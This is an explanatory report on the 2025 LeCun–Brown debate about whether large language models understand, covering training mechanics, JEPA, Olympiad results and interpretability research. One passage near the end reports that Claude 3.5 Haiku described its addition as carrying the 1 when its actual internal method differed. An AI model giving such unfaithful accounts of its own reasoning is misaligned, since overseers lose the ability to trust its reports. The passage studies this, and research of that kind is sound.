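# Do Large Language Models Understand? Yann LeCun and Adam Brown at Pioneer Works, November 2025

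## The event, the speakers and the coverage

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and do tasks. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs understand anything, and about whether larger versions could reach human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of things they can do. On Sunday 16 November 2025, Yann LeCun and Adam Brown discussed these questions before an audience in Brooklyn, New York. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, thinks that LLMs have only a superficial understanding of the physical world and that human-level AI needs another design. Brown, a physicist who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thinks that LLMs do understand and that their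 progress shows no sign of slowing.

### The evening at Pioneer Works

The host, Janna Levin, is a physicist and writer who directs the science programme at Pioneer Works, which Quanta Magazine calls a "center for art and innovation". Her series, *Scientific Controversies*, brings two scientists together to discuss a question their field has not settled. Its archive goes back to October 2014 and covers dark matter, string theory, ageing, whales and missions to Mars.

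The November 2025 event at Pioneer Works was a free hosted conversation titled "Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds". According to the listing for Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies*, doors opened at six and the conversation began at seven, with a DJ before and after and, if the weather allowed, stargazing in the garden with the Amateur Astronomers' Association. The questions for discussion were how close machines are to thinking, whether they will have minds, and what those minds might reveal about human ones. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the philosopher David Chalmers took part in the questions at the end.

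LeCun had appeared in the series before. On 8 September 2017, Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies No. 12* paired him with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. The announcement described machines as unable to "recognize a face, reproduce, or learn unassisted", and its questions were about whether future machines would exceed people in consciousness and will, and whether they would be malevolent. Eight years later, Levin could ask about the inner workings of a kind of machine that much of the audience had probably used that week.

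### LeCun, Brown and the week of the event

LeCun came to AI through machine vision. His 1987 doctoral thesis proposed an early form of backpropagation, which traces a network's error back through its connections to work out how to change each one. After a year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed convolutional neural networks, which search every part of an image for the same small patterns. Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, reports that bank machines using his digit reader at one point processed 10 to 20% of all cheques in the United States. LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003, and in December 2013 he joined Facebook as founding director of its research lab, FAIR. He shared the Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

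LLMs are in one respect a success for self-supervised learning, which LeCun had promoted for many years. A system trained this way learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its own data, so nobody has to label the data first. LeCun spent at least a decade trying to make this work for video. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, he says that language processing did not particularly interest him, and that he was surprised by how well a simple form of prediction works for text. His objection to LLMs therefore concerns what they predict rather than the use of prediction for learning.

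LeCun had also spoken publicly about grounding, the connection through senses or action between words and the physical things they describe. At an earlier debate organised by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, he argued that a language model without sensory grounding faces fundamental limits on its understanding, and Chalmers argued against that view.

Brown began his career as a theoretical physicist. According to the Aspen Center for Physics' short biography, *Adam Brown*, he studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, took a doctorate at Columbia and held posts at Princeton and Stanford, and his research covered black holes, the big bang, quantum computation and space elevators. He joined Google in 2018. His team there, Blueshift, works on the scientific and reasoning abilities of AI, and he is a core contributor to Gemini. During those years, language models went from what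 Pioneer Works called "babbling preschoolers" to gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Brown drew much of his evidence on stage from that progress.

On 11 November, five days before the event, the *Financial Times* reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave Meta within months to start a company. Smith places the report in the context of a change of direction at Meta. Its Llama 4 model had fallen short of expectations, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had shifted the company towards releasing LLMs and AI products quickly. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs. AIToolly's *Yann LeCun and Google DeepMind's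 Dr. Adam Brown to Discuss AI's Future* (2025), an advance notice of the Brooklyn event, repeated a line from the *Wall Street Journal* about LeCun's belief that "the siren song of large language models" had led much of his field astray.

On the night of the event, LeCun's departure from Meta was still a rumour. He confirmed it three days later, on Wednesday 19 November, writing on Facebook, "I am planning to leave Meta after 12 years" (quoted in Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup*, 2025). Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) describes a memo to staff that set the end of the year as his leaving date. Meta was to be a partner of his new company, AMI Labs, and by April 2026 LeCun was the company's executive chairman, according to Brown University (2026).

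Both men thus stood to gain from being right. Brown helps to build one of the leading LLMs, and LeCun was in early talks to raise money for an alternative to them. These interests are a reason to examine their evidence closely, though LeCun's scepticism is clearly older than his company. He had taken his side in the grounding debate while at Meta, and in October 2024 more than 1,000 people came to hear him lecture at Columbia University on how machines might reach human-level intelligence. In the lecture's title, he called for systems that can remember, reason, plan and have common sense (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

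### How a large language model works

Software first cuts a sentence such as "The cup fell and broke" into tokens, the units that an LLM reads and predicts. A token is a word or part of a word. Each word here is probably one token, while a rarer word such as "unbreakable" might take two or three. The software then turns each token into a list of numbers, because a neural network can only do arithmetic.

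The network consists of many simple, connected units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of the recording, includes a comparison from the conversation: neural networks were inspired by brains the way aeroplanes were inspired by birds, without copying the mechanism.

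Training starts with random parameters. Given the words "The cup fell and", the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and at first these probabilities are useless. Suppose that after some training it gives "broke" a probability of 0.2, and "broke" is the next token in the training text. The training program calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. The penalty is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and would have been 0.22 for 0.8. Backpropagation then finds whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and the program shifts every parameter slightly in the better direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

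According to Thoughtful Technologist's summary, such training became possible in the 1980s, when researchers replaced the units' on-or-off responses with graded ones. A tiny change to one connection usually has no effect on the output if the units are on-or-off, so the calculation cannot show which direction would help. With graded units, every small change has a small effect that can guide the next adjustment.

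A trained model writes in the same way. It produces probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop is called next-token prediction or autoregressive prediction, and LeCun's technical objections centre on it.

At this stage the model only continues text. If a user types a question, it may well produce five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on example answers written by people, people's ratings of the model's answers and, for mathematics and programming, problems whose solutions a computer can check. This training raises the probability of the kinds of answer that score well. The model still writes one token at a time, but its parameters no longer reflect only what tends to come next in existing text. "It just predicts the next word"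 accurately describes how an LLM produces its output, but it leaves out this further training.

No one enters the fact that cups are brittle into the network. The network incurs a smaller penalty when it gives "broke" a higher probability, and the same is true for countless other sentences about cups, floors and accidents. LeCun and Brown describe this mechanism in much the same way, but they disagree about whether predicting so well requires knowledge of cups or only knowledge of how people write about them.

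### Levin's quick questions

Early in the conversation Levin put some short questions to both men.

| Question | LeCun | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Does an LLM understand meaning? | "Sort of" | Yes |
| Is today's LLM conscious? | No, "absolutely not" | "Probably not" |
| Will any AI ever be conscious? | Yes, in time, but it will take new designs | Yes, some day, provided that progress goes on |
| Is doomsday ahead, or a renaissance? | A renaissance | A renaissance, most probably |

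These answers come from Thoughtful Technologist's summary and TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, both apparently machine-made. The two agree on current understanding, current consciousness and the renaissance, but only Thoughtful Technologist's summary includes the answers about future consciousness. Their agreement makes the shared answers somewhat more credible, though both summaries may rest on the same automatic captions. TeamDay's also contains at least one error, crediting Brown with work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, two years before Brown joined Google. The table is a fair guide to the speakers' positions but is less reliable for their exact words.

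In the first row, LeCun answers "sort of" and Brown "yes" to whether LLMs understand. According to TeamDay's summary, LeCun called their understanding "superficial" because it lacks grounding in physical reality. The two therefore disagreed about how deep the understanding goes and whether more training of the same kind can deepen it. On consciousness, Brown was slightly more open than LeCun, answering "probably not" and tying that answer to "appropriate definitions of consciousness".

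### The video and its reception

Pioneer Works later released the recording as "Do LLMs Understand? AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Spars with DeepMind's Adam Brown," a more combative title than the event's. The video's page on Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds* site has no date, transcript or viewing figures.

The video of the debate, Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025), was almost certainly public by Monday 15 December 2025, about four weeks after the event. The German edition of The Decoder covered the debate that day, according to Ground News' *Yann Lecun and Deepmind Researchers Argue About Llms* (2025), an entry on a site that groups press articles by story. Another site dates its copy of the video's description 23 December, but this is evidently not the release date, because the site gives the same date to The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview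 with LeCun that a podcast directory dates to 15 December.

Ground News lists only The Decoder's article on the event, and there is no known published response from other researchers. The Decoder led with the claim that LLMs are a "dead end" on the way to human-like intelligence. This is the site's paraphrase of LeCun's position, and it concerns where LLMs can lead. Readers who took it as a judgment of what LLMs can do now would miss the "sort of" and LeCun's acknowledgement, in the same article, that LLMs are useful and hold superhuman amounts of textual knowledge.

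The Decoder also likened LeCun's doubts to those of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for more than a decade that statistical prediction reproduces the patterns of language without a real understanding of cause or logic. The two agree more on the problem than on the solution. LeCun wants neural networks that learn in a new way, whereas Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that work on explicit symbols and rules. Levin had also hosted Marcus, in Pioneer Works' 2019 conversation *Minds and Machines*. In a blog post quoted in the BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years*, Marcus welcomed LeCun's remarks on the limits of LLMs but accused him of having "systematically dismissed and ignored the work of others for years", including Marcus's own.

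In December LeCun told The Information Bottleneck that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported that exchange and described LeCun's earlier conversation with Brown as an emotional debate, at least by the standards of AI researchers.

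## LeCun's case that language models understand only superficially

LeCun's case begins with the probabilities that an LLM assigns to every possible next token. Listing them is manageable because the vocabulary is finite, so 100,000 tokens need only 100,000 numbers. LeCun thinks language is unusual in allowing this, since the physical world does not come in tokens. He argues that a system trained to predict words has missed most of what a child, or even a cat, knows about the physical world.

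### Why video is harder to predict than text

A small grey image, 100 pixels wide and 100 high with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. That number has about 24,000 digits, and no computer could store a probability for each version. Real video has even more possibilities because it is larger, in colour, and made up of many frames. In Brooklyn, LeCun described the possible futures as "basically an infinite list of possibilities", as quoted by The Decoder.

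The size of the list cannot be the whole problem, because the number of possible 100-token texts is also astronomical, and LLMs handle this by predicting one token at a time. Researchers have tried a similar method with video. They cut the frames into small squares, convert each square into something like a token and train a large model to predict the next few frames. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that this "doesn't work that well", because the input lacks so many of the details to come.

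LeCun's usual example, given in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* from March 2024, is a camera turning slowly across a room. From the first frames, a system can predict that the wall will continue and that there may be a light. However good the system is, it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. A training program that compares pixels still penalises it for mispredicting the carpet, which covers many pixels.

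Asking for a single best guess makes the prediction worse, because the model averages the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the penalty is the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one. A pixel on the left-hand path will be either 1 (ball) or 0 (no ball). Guessing 1 or 0 gives an average penalty of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.25. The prediction with the lowest penalty is therefore a half-transparent ball on both sides, which never happens. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zürich, LeCun (2026) recalls meeting this problem about ten years earlier, when his group trained a network to predict two frames from the previous four and got blurred averages.

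His group also hoped that a network trained to fill in missing parts of images would learn something useful about their contents. The group tested this by reusing the network's internal features for tasks such as recognising objects. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast, these features were much worse than those of the same kind of network trained on labelled images. LeCun called the approach "a complete failure".

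Recent AI-generated videos may seem to contradict this. LeCun replies that a generator has to produce only one plausible video, which is far easier than representing all of them, and that it usually predicts in a compressed representation and adds the pixels afterwards. He also says the evidence is against such systems understanding the world. On this account, generators are more like his own proposal than his rhetoric suggests, because both predict in an abstract space. The main difference is that a generator's representation must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture.

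LeCun's argument from video to understanding also depends on the premise that intelligence requires grounding. Fridman objected that language is already a compressed record of what people have seen and done, so a model might be able to reconstruct how the world works from it. LeCun answered that language only approximately describes perceptions and mental models. He said people can picture a rotated water bottle or plan how to grasp something without using words, and that they learn most of what they know by interacting with the world. He accepted that the grounding could come from a simulated environment.

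It is less clear how far this applies to current models, because developers now train systems such as Gemini on images, audio and video as well as text. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the visual extensions of LLMs as "basically hacks" that did not give them intuitive physics. The newer models clearly do connect words with pictures to some extent, so his objection to them has to be that converting images into tokens is a poor way to learn from images.

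In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) added an objection that applies within language itself. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer incorrect, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 after 10,000. The formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that no mistake can be corrected. Neither assumption holds for a model that checks and revises its work, as developers now train models to do. The slides also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs were not good for. LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad the next year, which weakens this part of his case.

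### Counting the bytes

LeCun supports his view of grounding with a calculation. Developers train a leading LLM on about 30 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about half a million years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, about 10¹⁴ bytes would have reached the child through the eyes alone.

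The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes a second, but that would produce 10¹⁵ bytes, which doesn't match the total it reports. TeamDay's summary says two megabytes, and Thoughtful Technologist also gives 10¹⁴ bytes for both sides of the comparison, so LeCun almost certainly meant two. The 20-megabyte figure probably comes from 2024, when he used it both with Fridman and at Harvard. By the Zürich talk he had cut the rate for each nerve fibre to a tenth of his earlier figure.

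| | Harvard, March 2024 | Zürich, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | About 3 |
| Text in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁴ |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | About 10 | About 1 |
| Child's visual data by age four | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | About 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child compared with LLM | 50 times as much | About equal |

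In two years, LeCun went from estimating that a child takes in fifty times as much data as an LLM to estimating that the two take in about the same amount. LLMs do now train on more text, but most of the change comes from his lower estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries. He draws the same conclusion from both comparisons, so the exact ratio evidently matters little to him.

The lower rate fits the physiology better. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of retinal cells in guinea pigs, and about 2 to 3 bits for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. LeCun's present figure of one byte, or eight bits, is within that range, while his old figure of 80 bits is far above it. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's own background activity, gives a still lower estimate, with about a million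 bits a second leaving the retina and only about 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. At a million bits a second, a four-year-old has taken in less than a tenth as much data as an LLM, and at 10,000, less than a thousandth.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn in any case. At two megabytes a second, an hour spent looking at a ceiling provides 7.2 billion bytes, as much as about 16,000 novels, but teaches far less. LeCun answers in *World Models* that the redundancy of video is "a feature, not a bug", because self-supervised learning can find nothing in data whose parts are unrelated. He is right that learning needs some redundancy, and he adds that too much is unhelpful. Because the useful amount lies between these extremes, equal byte counts are weak evidence of equal opportunities to learn.

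Children who are blind from birth are a further difficulty, because they miss nearly all of the 10¹⁴ bytes and still grow up with a sound understanding of objects, space and cause. They can still touch, hear and act on things, so their case doesn't count against the need for grounding, but it does suggest that a four-year-old's intelligence doesn't come from the sheer volume of visual data. The calculation is most useful against the assumption that half a million years of reading must contain everything worth knowing, since by LeCun's count that reading is no more raw data than a small child takes in by sight.

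### Dishwashers, driving lessons and cats

LeCun's practical evidence is easier to judge. A seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time they're asked. On stage he pointed out that no robot could do that chore. According to Thoughtful Technologist, he proposed it as a test that an LLM will never pass.

Both examples illustrate Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of robotics, observed that computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people do without thinking, such as picking up an object. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and now do both so well that people don't notice how much work is involved. People notice the effort of playing chess because it is a recent activity that evolution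 has not made easy.

LeCun has extended the paradox as LLMs have improved. In his Harvard slides, he listed mathematics as a weakness of LLMs. In Zürich, he grouped proving theorems with chess as tasks that are hard for people but turned out not to be so hard for computers. This change is consistent with the paradox, but it means that success in mathematics can no longer count as evidence against his argument, which now rests mostly on physical tasks.

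Brown replied that LeCun was wrong to focus on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He argued that the level matters more. According to TeamDay's summary, the only known account of this example, he observed that a cat learns to walk in a week and a human in a year, which does not make the cat more intelligent. He also cited DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became much stronger at chess than any human after playing some 40 million games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. LeCun took the same facts as proof that computers are bad at chess, in the sense that they learn it so inefficiently.

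Brown's reply is an argument against inferring shallow understanding from slow learning. If AlphaZero's skill is real after 40 million games, an LLM's might be real after 30 trillion tokens. His reply also shows that much of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". LeCun defines it as the ability to learn new tasks quickly, so a slow learner falls short by definition, no matter what it eventually learns to do.

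The reply is weaker against the dinner table example. AlphaZero could play 40 million games because a computer can simulate chess exactly and with little computation. A robot cannot learn to clear a table by breaking 40 million plates, and the plates will differ from one kitchen to the next. Sample efficiency hardly matters where practice is easy or a good simulator exists, but in the physical world it can determine whether a machine ever becomes competent. The cat example has its own weakness, because a kitten is born with much of the circuitry for walking, while a human baby is born at an earlier stage of development.

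The same consideration weakens LeCun's example of learning to drive in 20 hours. A learner driver already has seventeen years' experience of moving objects, other people's intentions and roads seen from the passenger seat. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge helps by redrawing a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its objects, ladders and platforms. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the redrawn one. A fair comparison would first give the machine its own seventeen years of experience. LeCun could accept this and still ask why no one has built a system that can use general experience in that way, given that car companies have millions of hours of driving data.

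### How JEPA works

LeCun argues that machines lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He designed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to learn one. JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details.

In the example of the camera turning across the room, the system has both the earlier and the later frames during training. One network, the encoder, turns the earlier frames into a list of numbers, called their representation. A second encoder does the same for the later frames. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second representation from the first, along with the action if there is one (here, how far the camera turned). The training penalty is the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one, so the system never has to generate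 an image of the room.

The summary becomes abstract because the encoders are trained together with the predictor. The predictor can't predict the carpet's texture, so the penalty rises if the second encoder records it. It can predict that the wall continues and that the room has a corner. Training therefore makes the encoders leave out the texture and keep the wall and corner. LeCun compares this with the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume while ignoring the position of every molecule.

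The system can predict perfectly without learning anything about the video if both encoders ignore it and always produce the same numbers. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA consists of preventing it. One method adds a second goal, that the representation should carry as much information as possible about the input. Another, used in the larger systems, updates only the first encoder directly and makes the second a slowly moving average of it. LeCun wrote of the moving-average method in his Harvard slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

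The system can then use the trained world model to plan. It encodes a picture of the desired result, predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal.

### V-JEPA 2 and its robots

Meta's June 2025 V-JEPA 2 paper is the main test of this idea with real robots. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reprints its abstract. The researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video from a public collection to train a version that takes actions into account. Finally, they installed this version on Franka robot arms in two laboratories, where it picked up objects and put them down by planning towards a goal image. They had collected no data from those robots and gave the model no task-specific training or reward.

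Sixty-two hours of robot video is impressively little training for V-JEPA 2 to learn to move objects with one arm, and it is the strongest evidence that watching first reduces the data needed to learn to act. But the model had already watched a million hours of video, more than sixty times the 16,000 hours that the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. By LeCun's own standard of sample efficiency, his alternative is still far behind the child.

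The model did well on video tests but was not close to perfect. It identified the action in short clips of people handling objects 77.3% of the time. When it had to predict a person's next action in kitchen videos, it scored 39.7% with five guesses allowed, better than earlier systems built for the task. The researchers also connected it to an LLM, and the combined system scored highest among models of its size on several tests that involved answering questions about video. This suggests the two designs may end up as parts of one system, though LeCun usually presents them as rivals.

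Developmental psychologists test what babies know by showing them impossible events. A six-month-old pays little attention to a toy car that is pushed off a platform and floats, while a ten-month-old stares. LeCun reports a similar result for V-JEPA, whose prediction error jumps when a thrown ball vanishes in mid-air. He says this is the first time he has seen a fully self-supervised system acquire some common sense, though he puts "understands" in inverted commas when he talks about his own models too.

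### The physical world in 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University. In Zürich he said its field covers any system whose data are continuous, noisy and high-dimensional, including industrial processes as well as robots. He presented a new way of preventing collapse that runs on a single graphics processor and can plan simple pushing tasks in simulation, but his team has yet to scale it up. Clearing a table requires planning at several levels, as does travelling from New York to Paris, where someone first decides to get to the airport and only later thinks about the lift. LeCun said the problem of planning this way remains "completely open".

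Robots have come closer to loading a dishwasher than LeCun's remark on stage implied. In September 2025, two months before the event, the company Figure showed its humanoid robot loading one. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, which builds on LLM technology and produces movements from images and instructions. According to the profile published with his Zürich talk, LeCun has called such models "doomed" because they need vast amounts of training data. Loading a dishwasher in a company's demonstration is far from doing it in an unfamiliar kitchen on the first attempt, as a child can, but the demonstration makes it risky to say that robots never will.

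Driverless cars show the gap between skill and learning speed. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, but only in selected areas, with expensive sensors and after enormous amounts of training. LeCun calls robotaxis "very heavily engineered" and notes that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. Brown could cite the same cars as another example, like AlphaZero, of a system that learns slowly but eventually performs well.

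Waymo also trains its driving software in a simulator derived from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates video. LeCun told his Zürich audience that video generators are not world models and that people who want to control robots should not work on them. Yet Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, practised inside that simulation and then found diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps. It predicts the results of actions and uses those predictions to choose better actions, which is what LeCun asks of a world model. Minecraft is much simpler and more orderly than a kitchen, so JEPA may still prove the better design for robots. But researchers have shown that a model that generates video can also learn how to act.

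## Brown's case that language models do understand

Brown and LeCun agree that an LLM learns by reducing its prediction errors. LeCun sees the narrowness of that goal as a reason to doubt how much a model has learned. Brown thinks a simple goal can produce something far more complex, and his main example is evolution.

### From prediction to understanding

According to The Decoder, Brown argued that reducing prediction error at a huge scale can produce abilities that no one programmed, just as natural selection produced eyes and brains without a designer. Eyes and brains evolved because animals that could see and plan left more descendants.

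The comparison shows that this is possible, but not that it has happened in LLMs. LeCun could also use the comparison to support his own case. Selection builds only what is useful in a particular environment. For example, fish that settled in dark caves gradually lost their eyes. An LLM's environment during its initial training is mostly text, so it will acquire only what helps it predict text.

Brown next argues that predicting the next token at scale requires understanding the universe, according to Thoughtful Technologist's summary. As a small example, suppose the training text contains "48,213 plus 27,956 is 76," and the next token is "169". A model that can't add gives each of the 1,000 possible endings a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of 6.91, while a model that can add incurs almost no penalty. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and the web contains only a tiny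 share of their sums, so beyond a certain point, the only way to keep lowering the penalty on such sentences is to learn to add.

LeCun accepts the general principle. In his conversation with Manyika in *Dædalus*, he says the hope behind self-supervised learning is that a system trained to predict will come to understand the structure of its data. But he doubts that text contains enough of the world's structure.

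A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues supports this step in Brown's argument. They trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A second network could predict what was on each square from the model's internal numbers, with about 98% accuracy. When the researchers changed those numbers to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The model had evidently built a representation of the board because the board determines which moves are legal.

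Good prediction does not guarantee this, however. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut its accuracy from almost 100% to 67%. A model can thus predict well using shortcuts that fail when conditions change. To find out whether an LLM has learned more than such shortcuts, researchers have to give it new problems or look inside it, and Brown drew on both kinds of evidence.

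### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students from more than 100 countries. According to Scientific American, contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two days and answer each with a written proof that can run to several pages. The organisers choose new problems every year, so a model cannot have read the solutions during training.

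According to both summaries of the Brooklyn conversation, Brown said that Google's system beat all but the top dozen people at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the system scored 35 out of 42, solving five of the six problems perfectly, and that the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its work. The official results show that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. According to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), 35 was the minimum score for a gold medal, and the system tied with more than 40 students. "All but a dozen" is therefore too generous, though the error could be Brown's or the summaries'. The system still did at least as well as about 96% of a very strong field of teenagers, which is remarkable for a technology that had scored far lower a few years before.

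The problems were new, but most of them may not have required new ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that the five easier problems required only abilities that existing models had already demonstrated. On the first, the AI systems struggled with the geometry and worked through it using a lot of algebra. The third was "surprisingly straightforward". The sixth required almost every Olympiad skill at once, and Google's system failed to solve it. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Gary Marcus called the results impressive but noted that neither company had disclosed much about how its system worked.

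These objections limit what the result shows about originality, but they do little to suggest that the system was reciting. Applying a familiar method to an unfamiliar problem still requires recognising that the method fits and carrying it out correctly.

Brown answered the charge of memorisation more directly in a 2026 talk at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada. He described tests in which researchers wrote new problems resembling those in a published set. Models did almost as well on the new problems as on the published ones, according to Video Highlight's *Training Sand to Think*, a machine-made summary of the talk. Brown also kept a private test made from graduate exams at Stanford, and within 18 months models answered every question correctly.

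Models had done less well on other tests of this kind. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, apparently because numbers in such sentences usually matter. This is a good example of what LeCun means by superficial understanding. A correct Olympiad proof is much harder to explain this way, because one such mistake would invalidate it.

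### What a circuit shows

Even a perfect score does not show how a model reached its answers. Brown therefore also cited research on circuits, which are groups of connected parts in a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation. According to TeamDay's summary, he said that researchers have better access to an LLM's artificial neurons than to human ones because they can freeze, replay and alter the network. They had found circuits for mathematics in models that nobody had programmed to do mathematics.

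In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a clear example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". The model runs two calculations side by side instead of using the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1.

| Calculation | From 36 | From 59 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | About 36 | About 60 | About 92 |
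| Last digit | Ends in 6 | Ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

Later parts of the network combine the results. If the rough calculation narrows the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so that is the answer. Neither calculation is enough on its own, because the rough one leaves ten candidates and a final digit of 5 would also fit 15 or 85.

The part that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also becomes active in text that is not obviously about arithmetic, such as a list of academic references, where a journal's volume number and founding year together determine the year of publication. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help there. Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by suppressing or replacing one of its parts and checking whether the model's output changes as they predicted. This makes a circuit much better evidence than a correct answer alone.

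The circuit therefore shows that the model calculates the sum, using a general method that it learned in training and nobody designed. Whether this counts as understanding depends on what else understanding requires. A pocket calculator also has an addition circuit, and nobody thinks it understands numbers. Brown's side can reply that the calculator's designers understood addition and built it in, whereas the LLM learned its own method and uses it in settings as different as sums and bibliographies. A sceptic can still deny that the model knows what 36 apples are. LeCun would say that an adding circuit connects symbols only with other symbols, though TeamDay reports that he did not dispute the circuits themselves.

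One result in the Anthropic study is awkward for Brown. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from what people write about it, but had learned to do addition separately, and its explanation did not match its method. People are often wrong about their own mental processes too, so this does not show that the model fails to understand addition. But an LLM's fluent explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer, which makes it more important to examine the model's internal workings.

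Researchers can trace a model's computation only to a limited extent. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An Olympiad proof is far more complicated than a two-digit sum, and nobody has traced how a model produces one from beginning to end. Brown's evidence from circuits is strongest for small calculations and his evidence from performance for large ones, so he has to assume that what holds for the sum also holds for the proof.

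### Was progress slowing?

According to Thoughtful Technologist, Brown called the previous five years of progress extraordinary and saw no sign of slowing, while LeCun said that LLM progress was saturating. The Decoder reports that Brown expected progress to continue with more data and computing power.

There were reasons for both views. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that an LLM's average prediction penalty falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training. The penalty is roughly proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing, so each tenfold increase in computing cuts it by about 11%. The curve keeps falling, as Brown would stress, but each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much computing as the last. The limited supply of text also supported LeCun's view. TeamDay's summary describes the 30 trillion tokens used to train a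 leading model as effectively all the free text on the internet.

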